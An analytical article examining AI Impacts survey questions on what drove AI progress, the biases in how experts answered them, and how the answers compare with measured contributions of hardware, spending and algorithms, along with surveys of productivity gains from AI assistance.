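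Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training may make them less susceptible to this effect than the college graduates. They also argue that if examples of rare events would have lowered their respondents' estimates, those who had thought most about such events should already give low ones. Instead, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. But worried people may think about the subject more, so this is weak evidence that expertise protects against the effect.

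An experiment within the AI Impacts surveys gives better evidence about AI researchers. AI Impacts randomly divided respondents into two groups for the questions about milestones. It asked one group in how many years each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It gave the other group three dates and asked how likely the milestone was to be feasible by each. A respondent with a settled view should give the same forecast in either format.

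In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned people to give either years or probabilities when asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About 850 people in each group answered. Forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the group that gave years and after 34 in the group that gave probabilities. With random groups this large, chance and differences between people are unlikely to explain the gap.

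The 2016 results suggest that the question format matters most when people have little evidence to judge from. For truck drivers, the median answer in both groups was a 50% chance of full automation after 10 years. For surgeons, the first group's median reached 50% at 30 years, while the second group's did not reach it until 50 years. For AI researchers, the first group's median reached 50% at 50 years, but the second group gave only a 10% chance by then. In 2016, driverless vehicles were already on test roads, but nobody had seen anything close to an automated AI researcher.

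The hardware question resembles the harder cases because nobody has observed a decade of AI research with more expensive chips. If its wording affected answers as much as the format of the milestone question did, two versions could produce answers that differ by a factor of two. That would be larger than the difference between hardware and funding in 2022, when the median for hardware was 1.7 times the median for funding.

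Surrounding questions can also make a large difference to the answers. In 2016, people asked directly when machines could do every task gave a 50% chance after 40 years. Others first considered several occupations one at a time, then estimated when machines could do all occupations, and their median for a 50% chance was 90 years. When AI Impacts instead asked for the probability within 20 years, the medians were 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations. The two milestones are defined slightly differently, which may explain part of the gap, but Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through specific examples could have changed people's expectations.

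The questions on inputs also contain specific examples. Asking respondents to imagine insights arriving half as often may bring to mind a few famous ideas, although much algorithmic progress consists of small improvements in efficiency. A respondent who pictures a missing breakthrough could expect a much larger loss than one who pictures slightly less efficient training. AI Impacts asked about milestones in two formats and could average the answers, but it asked about each input in only one way, so it can't average across versions or measure how much the wording affected the answers.

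A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias caused by a question's wording. If the wording raises every answer by ten points, the median will be ten points too high whether 64 people respond or 3,000.

### Misjudging growth and reciprocals

People often misjudge quantities that grow exponentially. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed participants a pollution index that rose from 3 to 148 over five years and asked them to estimate its value five years later. At the same growth rate, it would reach about 22,000. Participants' estimates were far too low, and in tasks like this it was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

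The hardware question avoids part of this problem by stating the total change, so respondents don't have to compound anything. Those who think in annual rates may still get it wrong. Over ten years, a 20-fold improvement in computation per dollar is about 35% a year, and a 5-fold improvement is about 17.5%. Someone who adds the annual gains instead of compounding them gets 350% and 175%, and concludes that the 5-fold case lacks half the improvement of the 20-fold case. The true gains are 1,900% and 400%, so it lacks 79%.

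This mistake makes the medians harder to interpret. A respondent who believes that progress is proportional to computation per dollar, but makes the mistake, will answer 50%, which looks like a belief in diminishing returns. Some of the apparent belief in diminishing returns could therefore be poor compounding. Respondents who really think that each doubling adds the same amount avoid the error because their rule depends on the number of doublings.

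The words "half as far on a log scale" are accurate and will help readers used to logarithmic graphs, but they could cause a similar mistake. A hurried reader may remember only "half" and imagine half as much computation per dollar, when the question describes a quarter as much. If that reader thinks progress is proportional to computation, they will again answer about 50% instead of 75%. The worked example of 75 might correct the mistake for anyone who reads it carefully.

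People also misjudge *reciprocals*. Computation per dollar is the reciprocal of the cost of a unit of computation, meaning 1 divided by that cost. In *The MPG Illusion* (2008), Larrick and Soll studied another example, miles per gallon. Replacing a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 5 gallons every 100 miles. Replacing a car that does 25 with one that does 50 saves only 2 gallons, although the improvement looks more impressive. Most of the students in one experiment ranked such replacements by the difference in miles per gallon, and hardly any found the correct order. In another experiment, stating fuel use in gallons per 100 miles raised the share of people who chose the better replacement from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

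People can misjudge cheaper computing by comparing price cuts instead of how much computation a dollar buys. An 80% cut saves 84% as much on each job as a 95% cut, but a dollar buys only a quarter as much computation after the smaller cut.

Thinking in dollars is a poor way to describe AI research over this period, because laboratories used cheaper chips to do far more computing. It would suit a laboratory that needed to run the same job every year and spent the savings on something else. That laboratory would keep 84% of the benefit.

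AI Impacts reduced the risk by writing that costs fell "by a factor of 20", rather than by 95%, and by using "1/cost" in its example. A respondent who follows the example divides 5 by 20 and gets the right ratio. The misjudgement is more likely among people who ignore the example and rely on a general impression of how much cheaper computing became.

Technical training should help with all these calculations. AI researchers regularly use logarithmic graphs, and most could work out the number of doublings between 5 and 20 if asked, but it is less certain that they do so in the middle of a long survey. When AI Impacts tried some of its milestone questions on ordinary people recruited online, most showed the same format effect that it later found among researchers. Training evidently did not remove that effect, although answering in years instead of probabilities is a different problem from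 compounding.

The 2023 milestone answers also contain errors that the respondents' training should have prevented. About 7% of them gave probabilities that fell as the time allowed increased, as if AI were more likely to reach a milestone within 10 years than within 20. Most of these people must know that this is logically impossible, so they were probably rushing or had misread the question.

Researchers could therefore have answered 50% to the hardware question because they believed every doubling brings equal gains, made a mistake in compounding, misread "half as far", or guessed. So the 2016 median of 50% is poor evidence that the typical researcher thought in logarithms.

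### Answers of 0% and 100%

Grace and colleagues suspected that misunderstandings caused the surplus of 0% and 100% answers in 2023, which appeared for all five inputs. They did not say what the misunderstandings were, and several are possible.

Some respondents may have given the progress that would have remained rather than the progress that would have been lost, as the researcher in computer vision might have done. Someone who thinks that hardware made no difference would then type 100 instead of 0. Others may have imagined losing the input completely. Without any computers there would have been no progress in AI, so 100% is the right answer to that question. Respondents could also think that the field would have reached the same results a few years later, and answer 0% because nothing would have been lost permanently.

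Some of these answers may be sincere. Someone who judges progress by a single event, such as Deep Blue's victory, could mean 100%, and someone who thinks researchers had more computing than they could use well might mean 0%. Both views are extreme, but they are possible answers to the question as AI Impacts asked it.

A person's answers to the other inputs should help to separate these explanations.

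| Possible cause | What 0% means | What 100% means | Signs in the same person's other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the progress that would remain | Everything lost | Nothing lost | Ranks the inputs in the reverse of the usual order |
| Imagined the input disappearing | Input unnecessary | Input essential | 100% for several inputs |
| Counted only permanent losses | Progress merely delayed | Unlikely | 0% for several inputs |
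| Sincerely holds an extreme view | Input made no difference | All progress depended on the full amount | Moderate answers for other inputs |
| Hurried through | Nothing in particular | Nothing in particular | The same number each time, or impossible probabilities elsewhere |

These signs are imperfect, especially with only about three answers per person. Someone who answers 100% for computing, data and algorithms might have imagined losing each one completely, or might think of them as strong complements. A cluster of answers at 80 in all five questions would suggest that some respondents gave the progress remaining instead of the progress lost, because the worked example of a 20% loss leaves 80%.

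Grace and colleagues could exclude the falling probabilities from the milestone results because those answers were certainly wrong. They had no such grounds for removing an answer of 0% or 100% here. In 2023 every answer to these questions was within the possible range, so they couldn't use obviously invalid answers to judge how common misunderstandings were.

How far these errors shift the result depends on their cause and on whether one uses the mean or the median. Suppose the considered answers were spread evenly between 5% and 45% for researcher effort, and between 40% and 80% for hardware. The mean and median would then both be 25% for researcher effort and 60% for hardware, the same as the 2022 medians. The table shows how these figures change if some respondents give extreme answers instead, or reverse the scale.

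| Answers | Researcher effort, mean / median | Hardware, mean / median | Gap, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives a considered answer | 25% / 25% | 60% / 60% | 35 / 35 points |
| One in ten answers 0%, another one in ten 100% | 30% / 25% | 58% / 60% | 28 / 35 points |
| One in five reverses the scale | 35% / 30% | 56% / 56% | 21 / 26 points |

In the second row, the extreme answers pull both means towards 50% but do not change the medians, because equal numbers of people moved to each end. If all the extra answers were at 100%, the medians would rise too, but by less than the means. This is a good reason to rely on the medians, as AI Impacts did when it published the 2016 and 2022 results.

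The median gives less protection against people who reverse the scale. Someone who expects a 20% loss but types 80 looks like an ordinary respondent with a high estimate. In the invented example, nobody's considered answer is 0% or 100%, so a fifth of respondents could reverse the scale without producing any extreme answers. Removing the extreme answers from the real data would catch only the most obvious mistakes.

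Reversed answers move the results towards 50%, which makes the inputs look more equally important than respondents think they are. This matters for the preprint's argument that similar results across inputs count against a dominant driver. If many of the answers of 0% and 100% came from people who reversed the scale, others probably did the same with moderate numbers, and respondents saw a larger difference between hardware and researcher effort than the published results suggest.

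## How the judgements compare with measured contributions

Researchers began measuring the contributions of hardware and algorithms before AI Impacts ran its first survey. Their results provide a check on the survey medians, which may reflect guesses and misreadings as well as knowledge. If progress is counted in doublings of effective compute, measured growth rates suggest that slower hardware improvement would have reduced a decade's progress by about 5%, whereas the survey medians were 50% and 60%.

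Most of the measurements use the same basic method. Researchers collect AI systems and record each one's performance, date, and training computation. If two systems from the same month used different amounts of computation, the difference in their performance indicates the effect of extra computation. If two systems used the same amount a few years apart, the difference indicates the effect of everything else, which researchers usually call algorithmic progress. With enough systems, they can fit an equation that predicts performance from computation and date, and use it to estimate how much of the improvement each explains.

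### Chess programs and solvers

Three years before the first survey, Grace (2013) compared gains from hardware and algorithms in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* lists the fields as chess and Go, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, two kinds of problem-solving program, and some forms of machine learning. Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If those gains are measured in doublings, hardware supplied between half and two-thirds of the improvement, and halving the rate of hardware progress would have reduced the improvement by 25% to 33%.

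The records were noisy, and some fields may have attracted attention because they had improved so much. AI Impacts raises this concern about mixed integer programming, which covers planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Striking examples can mislead in the same way. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* quotes several from a draft of Grace's report. In one, a calculation became 43 million times faster, with a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. Hardware therefore supplied 39% of the doublings in speed, less than Grace's overall range implies.

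*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later comparison by Koch and colleagues of planning programs from about 2001 to 2020. Hardware made the programs 20 times faster, which happens to be the factor used in the survey. Better algorithms multiplied that speed by 9 on simpler problems and by 50 on problems that require whole numbers, for total gains of 180-fold and 1,000-fold. If hardware had improved only 5-fold and the algorithms had been the same, the totals would have been 45-fold and 250-fold. Both totals are about 75% lower, but the programs would have lost only 27% and 20% of their doublings in speed, respectively.

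Ho and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fichte and colleagues that came close to the scenario imagined in the survey. It used programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Fichte and colleagues ran versions from 2019 on a computer from 1999, and versions from the early 2000s on a modern computer. Both combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. However, the programmers who wrote the 2019 versions had modern computers to test them on, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have found the same methods on older ones.

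Someone running a chess program or a solver usually has one computer, so better hardware mostly means more computation for similar money. AI laboratories also bought many more chips, and measurements of AI progress usually count the extra computation from better hardware and from more chips together.

### Language models

Ho and colleagues applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, judging them by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They extended a scaling law so that the error depends on the date as well as on the size of the model and its training data:

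prediction error = A·e^(−at)/N^α + B·e^(−bt)/D^β

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *t* is the date in years. Ho and colleagues estimated the constants from the data. As *t* increases, the error falls as if the model were larger and had more text to learn from. The equation can therefore convert a year of better methods into an equivalent amount of extra computation.

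One study estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from algorithms, while the physical computation used for training grew about a million-fold. On these figures, physical computation accounts for 58% of the doublings in effective compute.

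Computation usually accounts for a larger share of progress if progress means a fall in prediction error. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide this fall between its causes, and attributed 60–95% of it to greater computation and 5–40% to better algorithms. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, larger models contributed 49%, more training text 32%, and better algorithms 19%.

These results are less certain than the percentages suggest. Algorithms and budgets improved together, and no pair of models in the data shows anything close to a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. The article, whose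 author also worked on the 2024 paper, calls this objection potentially devastating.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

Ho and colleagues' equation treats a better algorithm as equally useful at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this with new experiments. The researchers removed individual improvements from a small language model and measured how much extra computation it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would predict 21.7.

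They then compared the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total gain from algorithms of 3,360-fold, extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of the doublings in that gain, and the benefits of both changes grow with scale. At very small budgets, the gain from algorithms over the decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain the paper attributes to ten years of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). A field with less computing power would therefore have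 gained less from the same discoveries.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but shows no growth in efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer, because its advantage over the transformer stays at a factor of two.

The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The largest model had 29 million adjustable values, and Epoch AI notes that the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computation. The advantage of transformers could grow more slowly at larger scales than it did in the experiments.

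### Newer estimates from benchmarks and prices

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a broader measure of performance, combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. It separates the contributions of computation and algorithms by estimating the effect of computation within three families of Llama models, then attributing the remaining improvement in leading models to algorithms.

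The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale. Algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 points, roughly half of the gain, and computing contributed the rest. But the plausible range for algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 points, so computing's share could be anywhere from about 10% to 80%.

The central estimate is that better algorithms cut the computation needed 6-fold each year, with a range of 1-fold to 50-fold. Much of the uncertainty comes from differences between the model families. The estimate is 4-fold a year using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1, and the researchers could not explain why. Epoch AI's later review found similarly wide error bars across the literature. Its author guessed 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

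*The Price of Progress* examines what users pay instead of estimating training computation, which companies often keep private. It combines benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how quickly the price of a given score fell. To reduce the effect of profit margins, it looks separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

For these models, the price of a given score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 4.6-fold a year. The researchers divided this by an outside estimate of hardware improvement and attributed the remaining 3.2-fold yearly gain to algorithms. By this estimate, hardware accounts for 23% of the doublings.

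That share may be too high. The researchers assumed the cost of computation falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much each year. But the title of the source they cite describes a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, a factor of only 1.3. Using 1.3 would reduce hardware's share to 17%.

The choice of models makes an even bigger difference. The main estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. When the researchers included all open-weight models, the adjusted yearly factor on the same test fell from 3.2 to 0.85, which would mean algorithms became slightly less efficient. But the confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 1.7, so some improvement is also possible.

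### The case for Moore's law

Douglas and Verstyuk studied a much longer period and concluded that Moore's law was the main driver of AI progress. They estimated the total stock of computing in the United States by dividing yearly investment in computers by the price of computation, then adding up the results and allowing for equipment wearing out. The stock grew enormously, almost entirely because computation became cheaper, while spending on computers rose much more slowly.

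With their exponent of 0.2 on computing, a doubling of computing every two years adds one doubling of output every ten years. This matches the growth in AI papers and patents, but it explains only 25–30% of the faster growth in machine learning benchmarks.

The main problem is that Douglas and Verstyuk assumed AI research always used the same fraction of the country's computing. They acknowledge that this fraction probably grew. Nvidia's revenue was equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Their data are good evidence that cheaper hardware drove the growth of computing in general, but weaker evidence about AI.

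Their model also differs from the survey on which input matters more. The exponent on researchers is 0.8, so halving their number would reduce a year's output by 43%, while making computing four times as expensive, with spending unchanged, would reduce it by 24%. The 2022 survey medians were 25% for researchers and 60% for hardware. The survey question covered a whole decade's progress, so the figures are not directly comparable. The exponents come from research organisations' wage bills, so the model may underestimate how much AI researchers depend on computing.

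### Cheaper computing and more computing

A developer can increase the computation in a training run by finding cheaper chips, spending more money, or running the same chips for longer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in computation for the largest runs at about 5-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that hardware price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year. On these figures, cheaper hardware accounts for 16% of the doublings in training computation.

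Over ten years, hardware price-performance would grow about 14-fold and training computation nearly 10 million-fold. Factors other than cheaper hardware would therefore have to increase computation about 700,000-fold.

Higher spending probably explains most of that. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, which would account for 54% of the doublings and leave a little under 30% for everything else. Developers may have used their chips more efficiently or run them for longer, and some of the remainder may come from combining estimates that cover different models and years. The effect of longer runs is hard to isolate because they count as spending if a cost estimate charges for every hour of chip use, but not if it counts only the purchase of chips.

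Cheaper hardware used to account for a larger share of the growth in training computation. Douglas and Verstyuk cite earlier research in which training computation doubled every 18 months until 2010, then every 6 months until 2022. If hardware price-performance grew 1.3-fold a year throughout, cheaper hardware accounted for 26% of the doublings in the decade before the 2016 survey and 19% in the decade before the 2022 survey. The survey median for hardware, however, rose from 50% to 60%.

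Spending can also improve results after training, because users can pay for a model to compute more before it answers. *The Price of Progress* found that holding the cost of running the test constant roughly halved the yearly improvement on GPQA-Diamond among the best-value models. The effect was smaller on tests of mathematics and software engineering.

### Working through a decade

Cheaper hardware contributes an even smaller share once algorithms are included. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes its figure for algorithmic progress, about 3-fold a year, from Ho and colleagues. Combined with 5-fold annual growth in training computation, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for ln 1.3/ln 15, or about 10%, of the doublings in effective compute.

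Halving the rate of hardware improvement would therefore reduce progress by about 5%, if spending and algorithms followed the same path as before. The reduction is also 5% in the survey's own scenario, where costs fall 5-fold over ten years instead of 20-fold.

The result does not depend much on the exact growth rates. In each row of the table, one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

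| Assumption | Hardware's share of doublings | Lost progress if hardware improves half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Central figures | 10% | 5% |
| Price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, as in 2023–2025 | 15% | 7% |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7% | 3% |
| Algorithms do not improve | 16% | 8% |
| Training computation grows only through cheaper hardware | 19% | 10% |

The loss is only 10% even in the last row, where developers never increase their spending or run their chips for longer. The survey medians therefore imply that cheaper hardware had large indirect effects, that respondents had another unit in mind, or that many of them answered incorrectly.

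### Did cheap chips bring in the money?

Companies might have invested much less if chips had been more expensive. If halving hardware's rate of improvement would have halved the growth rate of all training computation, including the part that came from spending, lost progress would be 30%. That is much larger, but still well below the medians.

It would also require laboratories to be extremely sensitive to price. At the end of the decade, a dollar would buy 3.7 times less computation than it really did, but laboratories would use about 3,000 times less, which implies a price elasticity of about 6. The Chinese buyers who increased their spending on Nvidia's H20 despite its poor value were not this sensitive to price.

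A delay of a year or two in the spending boom is more plausible, but laboratories could have made up for the higher price fairly quickly. On the central figures, everything other than cheaper hardware increased training computation 3.8-fold a year, so a 3.7-fold difference in price equals about one year of that growth.

### Fewer experiments, fewer discoveries

Whitfill and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation to describe how the search for better algorithms depends on computing for experiments:

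dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

*A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *E* is the computing that laboratories use for experiments. The constant *λ* describes how much progress extra experiments add, and *β* describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at *λ/β* times that rate. Slowing the growth of experimental computing therefore slows algorithmic progress by the same percentage.

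In the worked decade, halving hardware's rate of improvement slows the growth of computing by about 8%. If computing for experiments slows equally, algorithmic progress also slows by 8%. Counting this effect raises the loss in overall progress from 5% to 8%. The 8% is close to an upper limit, because the equation leaves out researchers' own effort and algorithmic progress would take time to slow down.

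The larger benefits that algorithms bring at scale do not add much to the loss either. If computing gets all the credit for these scale-dependent gains (88% of algorithmic progress), the loss is still about 8%.

The calculation reaches 50% only if both indirect effects apply in full. Expensive chips would have to halve the growth of spending and of everything else that increased computation, and algorithmic progress would have to depend entirely on experimental computing. A respondent who gave the 2016 median could believe that all these inputs depend on cheaper hardware in this way, but that view fits poorly with the same survey's median of 40% for halving funding, which suggests that money mattered in its own right.

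### A different unit of progress

The choice of unit for progress can close the gap even without indirect effects. In the worked example, a decade of slower hardware improvement leaves the field with 3.7 times less effective compute. That is a 73% loss if progress is measured as effective compute, but a 48% loss, close to the 2016 median, if progress grows with the square root of effective compute.

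These percentages describe the same delay as the original 5%. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 3.7-fold shortfall takes about six months to make up. Most of the decade's growth in effective compute comes in its final months, so a field that is six months behind has lost nearly three-quarters of it.

However, the same unit also has to apply to the question about algorithms. Half as many doublings from algorithmic progress would leave the field with 1/243 as much effective compute at the end of the decade. On the square-root measure, that would be a loss of 94%, whereas the median answer was 50% in both years.

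Measuring progress in any other unit does not solve this problem. A 243-fold shortfall in effective compute must reduce any measure that rises with effective compute at least as much as a 3.7-fold shortfall does, but respondents in 2022 expected the smaller shortfall to reduce progress more. They may have understood "half as much progress" in algorithms differently, or may not have thought in terms of effective compute. A change of unit seems to be a better explanation than it is if only the hardware answers are considered.

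### Answers to an easier question

Respondents may also have confused cheaper computing with more computing. Someone who thinks about how much training runs have grown over the past decade could easily attribute all of that growth to better hardware, although most of it came from developers increasing their budgets.

Respondents may then have estimated computing's share of progress rather than the loss from slower improvement. In the worked example, computing accounts for 59% of progress and algorithms for 41%. The 2022 medians were 60% for computing and 50% for algorithms, much closer to these shares than to the losses the questions were about, which are 5% and 20%.

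| | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey median | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 survey median | 60% | 50% |
| Loss of doublings | 5% | 20% |
| Loss on the square-root measure | 48% | 94% |
| Share of growth in effective compute, counting all computing as hardware | 59% | 41% |

Two questions are too few to establish that this happened, and the close match for hardware may be a coincidence. The five medians total more than 200%, so respondents were not dividing progress into shares that add up to 100%. They might have judged each input's importance separately.

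This confusion explains the pattern better than any other single explanation, and it requires less extreme assumptions than explaining the pattern by an enormous response in spending. But some respondents may still have considered indirect effects or used a different unit, and the medians cannot show how many did.

### Why the measurements are not an answer key

An answer above 5% can be reasonable, because the 5% figure uses a particular unit and assumes that spending and algorithms stay on their actual paths. AI Impacts did not ask respondents to do either. Someone who thinks in doublings and expects expensive chips to reduce investment can defend an answer of 10% or 20%, and someone who thinks in effective compute can defend 73%.

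The measurements also divide the inputs differently from the surveys. The surveys have separate questions about data and algorithms, but Ho and colleagues could not tell whether models needed less data because of better methods or better data. In most of the measurement studies, "algorithmic progress" includes some of both.

Better data may account for much of the 3-fold yearly gain in the worked decade. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in training text, such as better methods for filtering web pages. On what the article calls a naive interpretation, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. If that is right, the gain belongs largely under the survey's question about data.

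Some computing is also hidden in the estimates for algorithms. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called *distillation*. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT with only 3% of the training computation. Studies usually count only the computation for the smaller model, so the saving looks like a better algorithm, although it depends on someone having trained the larger one first. (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to avoid this by leaving out distilled models.)

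The comparison is also limited because most of these studies concern language models, while the survey respondents work across many areas of AI. A robotics researcher may be right that her field depended on cheap chips, since it never received the budgets that language models did. In the decade used as the worked example, hardware's share is small mainly because spending grew so fast. It would be larger in a field where budgets stayed flat and algorithms improved slowly, as Grace found in 2013 for chess programs and solvers.

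## Other ways of asking experts, and how to ask better

AI Impacts asked researchers how much progress the field would have lost with less of an input. Other surveys have asked what more of an input would add, or what holds people back in their own work. In one case, researchers ran an experiment to check the answers.

### Unlimited computing

For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They approached attendees at random, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses. Their last question was how much faster AI would progress if all researchers had unlimited computing. Of the respondents, 51.2% expected the rate of progress to at least double.

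If unlimited computing would double the rate of progress, then the field is making half the progress it could make without limits on computing. This resembles the 2016 hardware median of 50%, but the hardware question covers only a fourfold difference in price. With unlimited computing, the answer depends on where the benefits of extra computing run out. Someone who thinks that every doubling of computing adds the same amount of progress, without end, should expect infinite progress. Anyone who expected the rate of progress only to double must have thought that another shortage, perhaps of ideas or people, would limit it.

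The question appeared on the same page as an OpenAI chart in which the computing power used for milestone AI systems doubled every 3.5 months. Respondents first had to judge whether that trend would continue, which may have made computing power seem more important.

### What holds researchers back

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked researchers in the United States about their own projects. The 2022 survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a list of about 31,000 people. Two-thirds of those who finished it worked in universities.

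When respondents considered the recent project that they thought had contributed most to their field, 90% said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of computing, and 51% of unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would hire people first, and about a fifth would buy computing first. Gelles and colleagues got the hiring figure by adding together two options, one for researchers and one for programmers or engineers, which gave hiring an advantage. Respondents had also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing.

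These questions are easier to answer than the hardware question, because a researcher knows which projects she dropped and why. The budget question also comes close to measuring how much a little more of each input would help today. But the average researcher's shortages may differ from those of the few laboratories that train the largest models. CSET found that heavy users of computing worried more about access to it and more often made it their first priority. Researchers also choose projects that suit the resources they have. One respondent described choosing work that a lack of computing would not block, and such a person could truthfully report that computing never holds them back.

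When Gelles and colleagues asked about the whole field, the same people put computing first. The table shows how many strongly agreed that each input had driven progress over the past decade or would drive it over the next. The last column gives the AI Impacts medians from the same year.

| Input | Strongly agree, past decade | Strongly agree, next decade | Median lost progress, AI Impacts 2022 |
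|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 59% | 40% | 60% |
| Data | 47% | 44% | 50% |
| Funding or support | 33% | 42% | 35% |
| Researchers | 32% | 35% | 25% |
| Algorithms | 31% | 53% | 50% |

The CSET columns count people and the AI Impacts column measures progress, so the close match between some of the numbers is a coincidence. But apart from algorithms, the inputs rank in the same order in both surveys, even though CSET respondents had no price falls to compare and no example percentages to copy. Computing is therefore unlikely to have come first in the AI Impacts surveys only because of its deeper price cut or the example percentage of 75.

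But CSET's statement was about more computing, so the surveys may also agree because people who answered the hardware question were thinking about computing in general.

Researchers' views about what drove past progress are also a poor guide to what they expect to drive future progress. Algorithms had the fewest strong supporters as a driver of the past decade's progress but the most as a driver of the next decade's.

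### AI assistance as an input

AI systems now help write the code for AI research, so they are an input too. Someone who says that AI doubles their output implies that they would lose half their current output without it, which has the same form as an answer to the hardware question.

In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and a small group of its own staff, how much they gained from using AI. To measure speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. To measure value, it asked three differently worded questions about how much more the respondent's work was worth with AI. The medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, which is equivalent to the work losing 29% to 50% of its value without AI.

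AI can speed up someone's work by more than it increases the work's value. Suppose an academic uses AI to build a small website, which takes a tenth of the working week and would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helped with nothing else, the week's tasks would have taken 3.9 times as long without it. But the academic would never have built the website by hand, and may not gain much from having it.

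METR expected two of its value questions to produce roughly equivalent answers, but they did not. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup, possibly because they knew about METR's earlier evidence that people overestimate the effect of AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample is unlikely to be typical.

Records of people's work can provide another estimate. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The paper treats these figures as a soft upper bound and puts the true gain in productivity substantially lower.

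### From faster work to faster progress

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an informal poll of about 130 people on the messaging service Slack in 2026. The median respondent reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which does not necessarily mean that Anthropic was making progress four times as fast.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why this does not follow. "Four times as productive" could mean that AI is worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast, that it is worth as much as having four times as many employees, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without it. Having faster employees would be worth much more than having more of them, because dividing work among more people causes delays.

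Even the first meaning does not imply fourfold progress, since researchers also need computing for experiments. The article assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If employees work four times as fast with the same computing power, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. The article also assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the rest, so overall progress is only about 1.75 times as fast.

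The exponents are guesses. The article describes labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which would put overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times its former rate. Anthropic was more cautious, estimating that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research thinks employees working about five times as fast would be enough.

The same assumptions give a rough check on the AI Impacts question about researchers. They imply that overall progress would have been about 21% slower if everyone had worked at half speed, which is close to the 2022 median answer of 25% for half as much researcher effort.

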